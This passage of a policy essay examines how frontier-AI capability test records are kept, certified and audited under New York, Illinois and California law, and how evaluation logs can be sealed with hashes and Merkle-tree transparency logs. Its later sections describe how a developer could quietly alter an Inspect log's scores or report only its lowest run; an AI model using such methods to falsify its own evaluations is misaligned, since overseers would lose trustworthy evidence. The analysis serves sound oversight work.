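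The clause required enough detail to replicate the procedure, so a developer could have complied by keeping a complete set of instructions, even if every repetition gave a different score. The European Code's standard is higher because results must be consistent.

No outsider can repeat the March test on checkpoint A without access to A, and the clause did not require developers to give anyone access or even to keep the checkpoint. A third party with only the file could run the same questions on another model, but this would show only that the instructions were usable and nothing about A. The clause could be read practically to mean that a competent tester who received both the file and the model should be able to run the test without asking the developer's staff for missing details. An official could check this by having an outside laboratory run the test, on the developer's premises if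 necessary.

The clause did not require developers to publish their test records either. A developer could have complied while holding the records under tight security, which would also have kept the test questions out of later models' training data.

The same question can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Suppose each of A's answers has an independent 46% chance of being correct. A faithful repeat with 200 new answers would reach the 50% threshold by chance about one time in seven, reversing the developer's conclusion even though nobody had done anything wrong. Repeatability therefore can't require the same verdict. The record needs to state the number of attempts so that a reader can work out how much two honest runs are likely to differ.

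Repeating the test is still a good way to catch large falsehoods. If the developer had reported 20%, the repeat would almost certainly come out far higher, and the inspector would not need the original logs to detect the problem. Smaller distortions are harder to catch. If a developer ran the whole test five times and reported only the lowest score, it would report about 42% on average, and a repeat at 46% would look like ordinary variation.

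The biology test also depended on two services that the developer did not control. The search service may return different pages two years later, and the company behind the scoring model may have changed or withdrawn it. A good record would contain every search result that A received and the version of the scoring model, as far as its provider disclosed it. An inspector could also have human experts score the stored answers in place of the scoring model.

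The search results are harder to replace. In a repeat, the model may search for something it did not search for in March, and the record will have no result for that query. The inspector could turn search off or give the model today's results, but either choice changes the test. Under the words "as and when reasonably possible", a developer would not have had to record the state of an outside company's search index, but it would have had little excuse for losing the results its own software had received.

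The standard still has meaning despite these difficulties, but a regulator would have had to spell out what "sufficient detail" includes. The December text gave no list, and courts had no time to interpret the phrase.

### The arguments for and against the repeal

The main reason given for the rewrite was to bring New York into line with California. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written soon after the December signing, describes Hochul's aim as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". It lists the agreed changes as a revenue threshold, lower penalties and an oversight office, without mentioning the test records. The amendment's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" but do not explain why the duty to keep those records was dropped. The clause may have disappeared simply because the legislature replaced the whole article with one modelled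 on California's law, which had no such clause.

Matching California's law is useful for documents that companies publish, because different reporting requirements for the same model double the work and may confuse readers. Developers also faced political uncertainty, since New York's law was signed days after President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. A law close to California's was easier to defend as part of a common standard.

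The argument is weaker for records that stay inside the company. A developer that kept its test files for New York would not have broken any rule in SB 53 or needed to write a second public report. New York also accepted other differences from California. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and it requires large developers to register. Illinois is adding independent audits from 2027, so developers won't have a single state standard anyway. New York could have kept the clause and still matched California's definitions and reports.

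Another objection would apply to a record duty in any state. Tests of dangerous capabilities may be poor predictors of what a model will do once millions of people use it, and thorough records don't make a weak test better evidence. Preparing the records takes time that engineers could spend improving the test, and a company that fears a fine for poor records may choose tests because they are easy to document. The clause set no standard for test quality, so a developer could have complied by keeping excellent records of trivial tests.

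This is a fair criticism of expecting too much from records, but not a good reason to do without them. Nobody can find out whether a test predicts anything without knowing what the test was. Suppose the invented developer's model later gives someone serious help with a dangerous virus. An investigator who had the questions, settings and answers could determine whether the March test had missed the relevant skill or been scored wrongly. If neither had happened, later training might have added the skill. An investigator who had only a statement that the model was "below threshold" could not determine any of this. Investigators of any incident, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, can use only the evidence that somebody kept.

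The cost of compliance depends on what the law requires. Test software already logs most of the relevant information, so the main costs of keeping the logs are storage and security. Long descriptions written for a regulator take more staff time and are worse evidence, because the author chooses what to mention. Requiring developers to keep the logs would have addressed much of the objection, but the repealed clause allowed them to write descriptions instead.

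### What the new office could add

Under the amended Act, a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is in charge of the law. DIGIT may make rules to implement the Act "as needed" and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. The Act's examples include requirements to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send frameworks to DIGIT.

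DIGIT could probably use this power to require transparency reports to state how many attempts the model had, which safeguards were on, and the hash of the tested checkpoint. It could probably also ask each developer for the hash of a log manifest, a measure that would also help the European AI Office.

A rule that restored the old retention duty would be easier to challenge than one that required a report. The power mentions reporting and publication but not retention, and a developer could point out that the legislature had just removed an express duty to retain test records. DIGIT could answer that the Act's list of examples is open-ended and that a company cannot report accurately on tests it didn't record. Under a reporting rule, companies would still need to keep at least the records behind their reports.

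The office has so far focused on setting up the system. It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide from late November, describes the portal and guidance on quarterly filings. It mentions the five-year duty to keep unredacted information but no proposed rule on test records. Such a guide could miss a draft rule, though companies preparing for January would want to know about one.

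The same guide advises developers to keep an "evidence file" of their evaluations, approvals and support for public statements. This is sensible for a company that may have to defend its statements, and it resembles what the December text would have required. The amended Act does not expressly require it.

Some critics doubt that the office can judge technical evidence. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the amended Act leaves outside assessment almost entirely to developers and that the Department of Financial Services lacks the necessary expertise. A new research centre may help. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Hochul has launched the centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

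The centre could be the kind of third party that the repealed clause referred to. Its staff could take a developer's file, load the tested checkpoint and run the biology questions again. But the amended Act doesn't require developers to give the centre the questions, the settings or the model. Unless DIGIT requires it by rule or a developer agrees to share them, the centre would have to write its own test and run it on whatever version the public can use.

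## Signatures by company officers and auditors

A law can require a named person to vouch for the record of a test that outsiders can't repeat. From 2028, Illinois will require a signature of this kind each year from an outside auditor, but not from anyone at the company. Older laws on cybersecurity and company accounts require executives to sign, and they offer some evidence of how well such signatures work.

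### What a signature adds

A signature makes one person answerable for a published test result. Engineers usually run the test, a manager summarises it, and a lawyer edits the summary before the company publishes it. Without a signature, each of them can blame someone else if the published figure turns out to be wrong.

A signature's value as evidence depends on whether the law requires the signer to check certain things before signing (a duty to inquire) and whether it holds the signer or the company liable for false statements. Liability without a duty to inquire can backfire, because the safest person to sign is then someone who knows very little.

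The wording of the statement matters as much as the penalty. In the invented biology test, checkpoint A got 46% of its 200 answers right, just under the company's 50% threshold. The company's head of safety could certify any of the following:

- **The test happened.** This would be true even if the scoring was wrong. She could confirm it by looking at the logs.
- **The result is true.** She would have to check which checkpoint the testers loaded, how the scoring model marked the answers, and whether anyone had run the test at other times and got a different score.
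- **The company complied.** This depends on what the law and the company's own framework require. If the framework promises only "a biology evaluation before each release", the company complied even if the correct figure was 56%.

A certificate of compliance may be the weakest evidence about the 46%, although it sounds the most impressive because it covers the whole company. Each of the three statements identifies the tested weights only if it includes the hash of checkpoint A.

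### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House had passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the law follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and it covers the same large frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is the compulsory audit, which neither of the other states requires.

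The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year from 1 January 2028 to audit its compliance with Section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would check incident reporting mainly through the incident procedures in the company's framework.

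The audit report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, and describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit".

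The lead auditor certifies compliance. For the biology test, an auditor would check whether the framework promised the test, whether the company ran it, and whether the published summary matched the internal result. An auditor who suspected bad scoring could investigate, because a materially misleading summary would breach Section 10. But the Act doesn't require auditors to rescore any of the 200 answers. The audit is annual, so it could come months after the model's release, and it covers the whole company, so an auditor with limited time might look closely at only a few tests.

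The signature carries little liability under the Act. The Act's civil penalties, which have the same limits as New York's, and its ban on false statements apply only to developers. An auditor who knowingly certified a false result would face no penalty under the Act, though other laws, such as those against fraud, might apply. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have expressly forbidden auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations in their reports.

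The main remaining safeguard is the auditor's reputation. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, makes this argument by comparing AI auditing with accounting. Large accounting firms risk their reputations when they approve clients' accounts, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving those of the energy company Enron. The comparison is weaker for AI because so few companies are large enough to need an Illinois audit. An accounting firm with thousands of clients loses little business if it refuses to sign and one client leaves, but a small AI audit firm may have only two or three clients, and each chooses its auditor every year. The Act bars auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result, but auditors will still want to be hired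 again.

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect a small pool at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed such standards for financial statements. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised AI risk framework is a voluntary one that NIST, the federal standards institute, released in 2023.

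### Evidence that stays with the company

Under the Illinois Act, auditors must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. But the Act lets the developer impose security rules, including restrictions on "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials," and require the auditors to work on its premises.

An auditor could spend a week reading logs in the developer's offices and leave with a conclusion but no copies of the logs. If the developer later deleted the logs, the signed report would remain, but nobody could check whether the auditor had read them correctly or whether the developer had shown all of them. The Act requires the report to describe the nature of the information reviewed, but that description could be as brief as "logs of biological and cyber evaluations".

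The retention duty doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", but "a frontier model" could mean any of the developer's frontier models or only those the audit covered. Under the first reading, the developer must keep every audit report until five years after it stops deploying frontier models. Under the second, the period could end much sooner. The duty falls on the developer, not the auditor, and failing to keep the report carries no civil penalty.

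On request, state officials can have "access to the third party's report, with redactions", which gives them little more than the public gets. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full report on request. Illinois legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain more sometimes, since the Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that the state holds from public-records requests. The attorney general might get such papers through a lawsuit, but by then the company may have prevented the auditor from making any.

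Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions, because an audit firm holding several developers' logs would attract thieves as much as a central archive would. But an auditor could preserve evidence without taking the logs away by printing the hash of a log manifest above the signature. An investigator could then check whether the files the company produced were the ones the auditor had seen. The Act doesn't require the hash, and a developer could cite its own restrictions on note taking to refuse it, but the auditor could then refuse to sign without it.

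Another provision requires the summaries in a large developer's transparency report to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". It doesn't cover the audit report. If the formats were consistent, software could compare these claims across companies and releases, and might reveal that a company had quietly raised its threshold from 50% to 60%. But the Act doesn't prescribe a format or any fields, so a developer could comply with a file that contains only the words "below threshold", without the hash of the tested checkpoint.

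### The missing officer

SB 315 doesn't require any company officer to sign the framework, the transparency report or the quarterly summaries of internal risk sent to the state. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The agency decides the statement's form, so it could add a signature line. But the Act requires the statement to cover the company's identity, owners, addresses and contacts, so an officer who signed it would be vouching for those details, not for any test.

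Two provisions still involve senior staff. The auditor must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior personnel responsible for compliance, and Latham & Watkins suggest formally appointing a chief AI safety officer or equivalent. The company must also let employees who manage the risk of serious incidents report concerns anonymously, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If an engineer reported that a colleague had deleted test runs, the executives would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been told.

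SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general each year. The statement would have had to describe how the officer verified compliance, which materials the officer reviewed, and what testing supported the conclusion. In effect, this was a duty to inquire, because an officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or lie. The bill also required the developer to keep its test records, so an investigator could have compared the officer's description with them.

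Earlier versions of the bill required developers to make such statements under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have qualified. Opponents, including some start-up investors, warned that developers could go to prison over paperwork, and in August 2024 the bill's author replaced the perjury wording with civil penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. SB 53, which replaced it a year later, has no equivalent officer statement.

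On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The executives signed a promise about how their companies would behave, rather than certifying that a particular record is true. Their signatures would make a breach more embarrassing but would not give an investigator any evidence about a test.

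The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires equivalent independent audits, and the accord is voluntary. Congress could provide a substitute, but the federal FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, and on 10 September MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled.

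### California's rules for auditors

California instead regulates auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills into law on 9 September 2026.

According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering, and the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor conducted the audit as the law requires. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

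A registered auditor signs a statement about the auditor's own work. The statement would be true of a properly conducted audit whether it found serious violations or missed them. The signature helps in cases of negligence or bias, because an auditor who skipped a required step or had a prohibited interest in the client would have signed a false statement. Unlike Illinois, California can also remove that auditor from the market.

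AB 1405 would help later investigators much more if it required auditors to keep their evidence. The March 2026 version in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* required auditors to keep the evidence supporting an audit for ten years, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the same duty in an earlier draft. The digest of the enacted law doesn't mention this duty. Digests leave out details, so the law may still include it, but the drafts alone don't show that it does.

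The other law, SB 813, creates an official status for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, who are called independent verification organizations. Its full text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for this status and the procedures for revoking it. Those procedures must take into account material misrepresentations in audit reports and failure to "maintain adequate documentation". This gives an organization a reason to keep its working papers, though the law sets no retention period.

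SB 813's five-year retention duty applies to information that an organization redacts from its yearly report to the state. That report summarises the organization's standards and methods and any changes to its governance or funding, so an organization could comply with the duty without keeping any logs from a developer's test. Under a stricter early draft, private bodies would have certified developers and kept documents related to their work for ten years, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*.

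SB 813, as enacted, states that developers do not have to engage one of these organizations or undergo an audit. This provision came with amendments on 24 August that also removed a proposed state commission on AI standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the provision but still considered a state framework for such organizations premature. Developers may choose an audit anyway, because the law makes one relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Since the auditor's signature has some value in court, developers may also be tempted to look for an auditor who signs easily, which makes the rules on losing the official status important.

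An auditor's official status in California might also serve as evidence in Illinois, where developers must choose an auditor with "demonstrated competence". However, California's criteria are due on the same day that the Illinois audit duty begins, and the California register may open a year later, so the first Illinois auditors may have to demonstrate their competence in some other way. In Virginia, which is further behind, legislators have asked a commission to study how the state might license AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition.

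### New York's cybersecurity certificates

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also house the new AI office DIGIT, has collected signed cybersecurity certificates from banks, insurers and other financial companies since 2018. Its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, requires each company to report every April on whether it met the rule in the previous calendar year. Under the current version of section 500.17, the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the report.

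Company officers can sign one of two documents. One certifies that the company materially complied, based on data and documentation sufficient to show it. The other acknowledges that it did not, identifies the requirements it missed, and gives a timetable for meeting them. The company must keep the records and data supporting either document for five years and let the department examine them.

This design addresses several weaknesses in the AI laws. The signers need evidence before they sign, and that evidence must be preserved. The security officer is likely to understand the technical details, and the chief executive can fund repairs. The second document gives executives something truthful to sign when things have gone wrong. If they could only certify compliance, an executive who knew of a small failure would have to either make a false statement or miss the filing.

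The department has punished companies for false certificates. In April 2021, National Securities Corporation, a broker that also sold insurance, agreed to pay $3 million. It had failed to report two of its four cyber incidents and had certified its compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A month later, the life insurers First Unum and Paul Revere agreed to pay a combined $1.8 million. They had certified compliance for 2018 despite a similar gap.

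Both cases arose under an earlier version of the rule, which required one signature from a board member or senior officer and offered no way to acknowledge failure. The department discovered each false certificate while investigating break-ins, and nobody could have found the problem by reading the certificate. The signature was useful afterwards because it let the department punish the false statement as well as the weak security. The companies paid the penalties, so the cases don't show that the signers faced consequences.

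A login control is much easier to check than a test result. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in. But an officer who certifies that a model can't give serious help with a biological weapon is making a judgement that experts may dispute. An AI certificate could avoid this by covering facts about the record, such as the checkpoint's hash, the settings and the number of runs, and leaving the judgement about danger to the risk assessment.

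### What Sarbanes-Oxley shows

The best-known officer signatures in the United States are those required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them.

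Section 906 adds a separate certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to twenty years and $5 million.

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Prosecutors accused him of directing a fraud that inflated the company's earnings by about $2.7 billion. His signature on the accounts proved that he had vouched for them, but prosecutors also had to prove that he knew about the fraud. Five former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers argued that subordinates had committed the fraud and hidden it from him, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

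The acquittal doesn't show that the certificates were useless, because Weston Smith, one of the former finance chiefs, had pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. In 2009, a judge in a civil case brought by shareholders, where the standard of proof is lower, held Scrushy liable for about $2.9 billion. Scrushy's two cases suggest that civil liability is easier to impose than criminal liability on a senior person who claims ignorance, and that SB 1047's author gave up less than it seemed by dropping perjury from the bill.

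Researchers have also tried to find out whether investors value such certificates. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the leaders of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of recent financial reports. The economist Beverly Hirtle studied the 42 bank holding companies among them and found that their share prices rose more than market movements could explain when their executives certified. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied a wider group of companies and found no significant market reaction to whether a company's leaders had certified.

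The results may be compatible, since outsiders find banks' finances particularly hard to judge and may learn more from a sworn statement about a bank than from one about another company. If so, signatures might also tell outsiders something about AI developers' tests, which they can hardly see. But both studies measured investors' beliefs, which can be wrong, and not whether the reports became more accurate.

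The main designs differ in what the signer vouches for and in whether anyone must keep the evidence:

| Rule | Who signs | What the signer vouches for | Evidence someone must keep | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Lead auditor | Results of a yearly compliance audit | The audit report, but not the test logs | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | The company's compliance | Records of the tests | Vetoed in 2024 |
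| California AB 1405 | Registered auditor | That the audit followed the law | Audit evidence for ten years in drafts, unclear in the final law | Law, with registration required from 2029 |
| 23 NYCRR 500.17 | Highest-ranking executive and security officer | Material compliance, or a failure to comply | Supporting records for five years | In force |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The accuracy of financial reports | Auditors' working papers for seven years, under related rules | In force |

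### Accountability, ritual and good faith

Officer signatures are most useful as evidence that the list of test runs is complete, which hashes can't establish. An officer who has to certify "these are all the runs" must ask the engineers how many there were, and may have to compare their answer with the computing bills. The engineers know that someone senior will be answerable for what they report. If omitted runs later turn up, an investigator has a specific false statement to pursue and a named person to question.

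But signing can become a formality. An officer who signs dozens of documents each quarter will rely on staff to prepare them, and in large companies those staff often ask their own subordinates for internal certificates. These certificates can alert the officer to problems, since a junior manager may refuse to sign something false. They can also leave no one clearly responsible, because each signer relied on someone else. The officer may then sign a statement that lawyers have qualified with phrases such as "to my knowledge" and "in all material respects", without learning anything about the test.

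The good-faith defence sharpens this tension. Like the California and New York laws, SB 315 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Without such a defence, a developer could be penalised for an honest error, such as its scoring model marking correct answers as wrong, and companies would respond by publishing less. Ignorance satisfies only the good-faith requirement, though. An officer who approved the 46% figure without asking how many times the test had been run might have acted in good faith, but a court could find the failure to ask unreasonable.

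SB 315 doesn't list any checks that a company must make before publishing a result, so it is hard to predict what a court would consider reasonable. It also doesn't specify whose good faith counts when an engineer hid some runs and the executives who approved the summary didn't know. A named signer with a defined duty to inquire would make both points clearer. If the law required the signing officer to confirm the checkpoint's hash, the settings and the number of runs, the officer would have a good defence only if they had made those checks.

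The maximum fine under SB 315 for a first violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company it covers and trivial for the largest developers. A company might accept that risk to avoid delaying a profitable model, but an officer who could personally lose a job, a bonus or the right to run a company would weigh the risk differently. Personal penalties might also make capable people reluctant to take the post, or lead them to demand so many checks that harmless releases slow down.

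DIGIT could try a modest version without a new law, because it is allowed to add reporting requirements to New York's Act. Its parent department's cybersecurity rule already provides a working model. DIGIT could ask an officer to sign each transparency report's account of the tests and let the officer admit that records are missing. A developer might object that the legislature chose not to require such a signature. DIGIT would find it harder to copy the five-year duty to keep supporting records, for the same reasons that the repealed test-record clause is hard to restore by rule. Without that duty, the company could delete the logs soon after the officer signed.

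## What an evaluation log contains and how it can be sealed

An officer or auditor who vouches for a test usually has to rely on its evaluation log, so the log's format limits what they can check. Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields of an Inspect log, and its *Log Files* explains how to store, convert and edit the files.

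### The biology test as an Inspect log

In the invented biology test, the scoring model marked 92 of checkpoint A's 200 answers correct. If the developer had used Inspect, the software would have written a log with these parts:

| Part of the log | What it contains | Link it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name, version, source file, name and location of the question set, question ids | Configuration |
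| Model | A name, with an optional server address and loading options | Weights, but only weakly |
| Settings | Sampling settings, number of attempts, limits on length, time and cost, changes made during the run | Configuration |
| Code revision | The saved version of the test code, a flag for unsaved changes, versions of other software | Configuration |
| Transcripts | The question, messages, tool calls and output for each attempt | Configuration and completeness |
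| Scores | The mark for each attempt, any explanation, and the totals | Completeness |
| Errors | What stopped a run or an attempt, and which attempts Inspect retried | Completeness, within one run |
| Edits | New values, with the editor's name, the time and an optional reason | None directly, but they show whether the record is still the original |

The log is most useful as a record of how a test was configured. One command exports a run's settings to a file, which another tester can use to start the same run. Keeping the log would have given a developer most of what New York's repealed clause required, although the other tester would still need the model and the test code.

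Some configuration entries may not identify exactly what was run. The task version is a label, so two different sets of questions could both be "version 2". The code revision is more reliable because it comes from Git, which identifies each saved state of the code by a hash. But if the flag shows unsaved changes, the hash doesn't identify the code that ran. The format also has no dedicated field for the developer's safeguards, so the tester would have to write "safeguards off" in the free-form metadata. If the tester wrote nothing, a later reader couldn't tell whether the safeguards were on.

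By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. These raw copies show what the software sent to the model's server, so they can reveal that a setting never reached it. A tester who wants them for all 200 answers has to turn on full logging before the run.

A reader can check whether a log is complete by comparing the planned number of attempts with the number completed. If the log gives 200 and 197, three attempts are missing from the result. The run's overall status is less reliable, because after a crash the operator can mark unfinished attempts as terminated, and Inspect may then give the recovered log the status "success". If the developer deletes a whole run, the other logs won't show a gap, because Inspect labels runs with unique codes rather than consecutive numbers.

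No field supports the deployment link. The log describes one run, and the developer may not decide which model to release until months later.

### Model names

The model field contains text such as "openai/gpt-4". If an engineer replaced the weights in a folder called "checkpoint-A" and ran the test again, both logs could contain the same model name. The log does list fallbacks, in which a different model answered instead of the one requested. Without that list, a reader might credit checkpoint-A with another model's answers.

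The provider's response sometimes includes a more precise model name. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a converter for Inspect logs that uses this response to replace "gpt-4o-mini" with "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". The dated name narrows down which model was tested, but the reader still has to trust the provider to use one name for one set of weights.

UK AISI's list of fields doesn't include one for a hash of the weights. Testers can add a hash to the metadata, ideally with a script that computes it just before the model loads, because a hash copied from an older document may belong to a different checkpoint.

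### Common reporting formats

Batzner and colleagues describe Every Eval Ever, a common format and public collection for test results. It takes results from Inspect, other test software, leaderboards and papers, and in May 2026 it covered 22,235 models. Each record must name the model, the test software and the source of the result, but it can omit the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), the length limit and the platform that ran the model.

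Contributors often leave out the optional details. On average across the collection's 31 source formats, 100% of records included the model's name, but only 27% included the platform and 23% the temperature. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter format would exclude many existing results. The missing details can matter a great deal. Testers have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge benchmark because they used different test software.

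*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for the reports that developers publish about chemical and biological tests. It requires a developer to state at least which versions it tested, whether any of them was identical to the released model, and which safeguards were active. To get full credit, a developer that tested only earlier versions must also estimate how their capabilities differ from the released model's. The invented developer would have to do this because it tested A and released C.

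STREAM also requires an account of the prompts, tools and sampling methods. For full credit, the developer must add the exact sampling settings and the limits on time and length. Neither STREAM nor Every Eval Ever requires a hash of the weights. STREAM's example of good reporting identifies the tested version by a name and a time, down to the second. An inspector could use the name and time to find the checkpoint in the developer's files, but couldn't recompute them from the checkpoint the way they could recompute a hash.

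*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which did not yet exist when the companies wrote the reports. None of the three gave full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities.

One of their examples shows how a setting can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer per question. The test's makers recommend a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and the makers published their recommendation only later. But someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no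 better than o1 at virology.

These practices may have improved since 2025. But even a report that meets every STREAM requirement is the developer's own description of the test.

### Edits with and without a trace

Testers sometimes have good reason to change a finished log, for example if the scoring model marked correct answers as wrong because they used unusual units. Inspect's editing function keeps the old score next to the new one, records the editor's name, the time and any reason given, and recalculates the totals.

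But nobody has to use this function. UK AISI's instructions also show how to load a log, change it "as required" and save it to the same place. Suppose the scoring model had actually marked 104 of the 200 answers correct, or 52%, which is above the developer's 50% threshold. An employee could change twelve marks directly, have Inspect recalculate the totals and save the file. The log would then show a score of 46% and contain no record of an edit.

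A hurried forger might overlook the rest of the log, leaving an answer marked wrong beside the scoring model's explanation of why it is correct. An auditor could search for such contradictions, but a careful forger would change the explanations too. The editing function offers little protection against a dishonest employee, because the editor's name is only text that the employee types.

The developer's storage may not prevent changes to the logs either. Inspect can save logs to Hugging Face's storage buckets, but UK AISI warns that the contents of these buckets can be changed, and advises users to choose unique paths so that they don't overwrite earlier logs.

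### Sealing the files

A seal doesn't prevent edits, but it lets other people detect them. The developer first computes a hash of every file that matters to the test and lists the hashes in a manifest. For the biology test, a small manifest might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| First weights file of checkpoint A | 7c1e…a4 |
| Second weights file of checkpoint A | 03bd…9f |
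| System prompt | e852…17 |
| Test questions | 51fa…c0 |
| Scoring code | b96d…3e |
| Inspect log | 2a47…d8 |

With SHA-256, a common method, each full hash would have 64 characters. The manifest is a file too, so the developer can hash it and get one short string that covers all six files. If an employee later changes the twelve marks, the log no longer matches its line in the manifest. If the employee corrects that line, the manifest no longer matches its own hash. (Inspect can write a file that UK AISI also calls a manifest, but it lists the logs' headers and file names, without hashes.)

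Next, the developer signs the manifest's hash, which shows who vouched for the files. But the developer still has the signing key, so it could alter the log in June, sign a new manifest and claim it dates from March. To rule this out, the developer sends the hash to an independent timestamping service in March. The service adds the current time and signs the two together. It receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about dangerous viruses. The timestamp proves the manifest existed by that time, though not when the test took place.

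A dishonest developer could still get timestamps for two manifests in March, one with the original log and one with the altered log, and later show only the one it prefers. The last step, entering the signed hash in a transparency log, makes this riskier because nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. An investigator could find both entries under the developer's name and ask for the files behind each.

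### How a transparency log proves an entry

Transparency logs commonly arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that lets a reader check one entry without downloading the others. Suppose a register has eight entries, and the biology manifest is entry 3. The register's software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, and then combines the hashes in pairs:

- Four hashes cover two entries each: h12 = hash(h1, h2), and in the same way h34, h56 and h78.
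- Two hashes cover four entries each: h1234 = hash(h12, h34) and h5678 = hash(h56, h78).
- One hash, the root, covers all eight: root = hash(h1234, h5678).

The operator of the register signs and publishes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the register, the operator gives the inspector the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The inspector computes h3 from the entry itself, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the published one, the entry is in the register and nobody has altered it, because any change to the entry would change h3, h34, h1234 and the root.

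Each time the register doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The tree also lets readers check that the operator only adds entries. When entries 9 to 12 arrive, the new root is the hash of the old root and a hash covering the four new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can use the second hash to confirm that the first eight entries are unchanged. A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the register and show them to different people, so some outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

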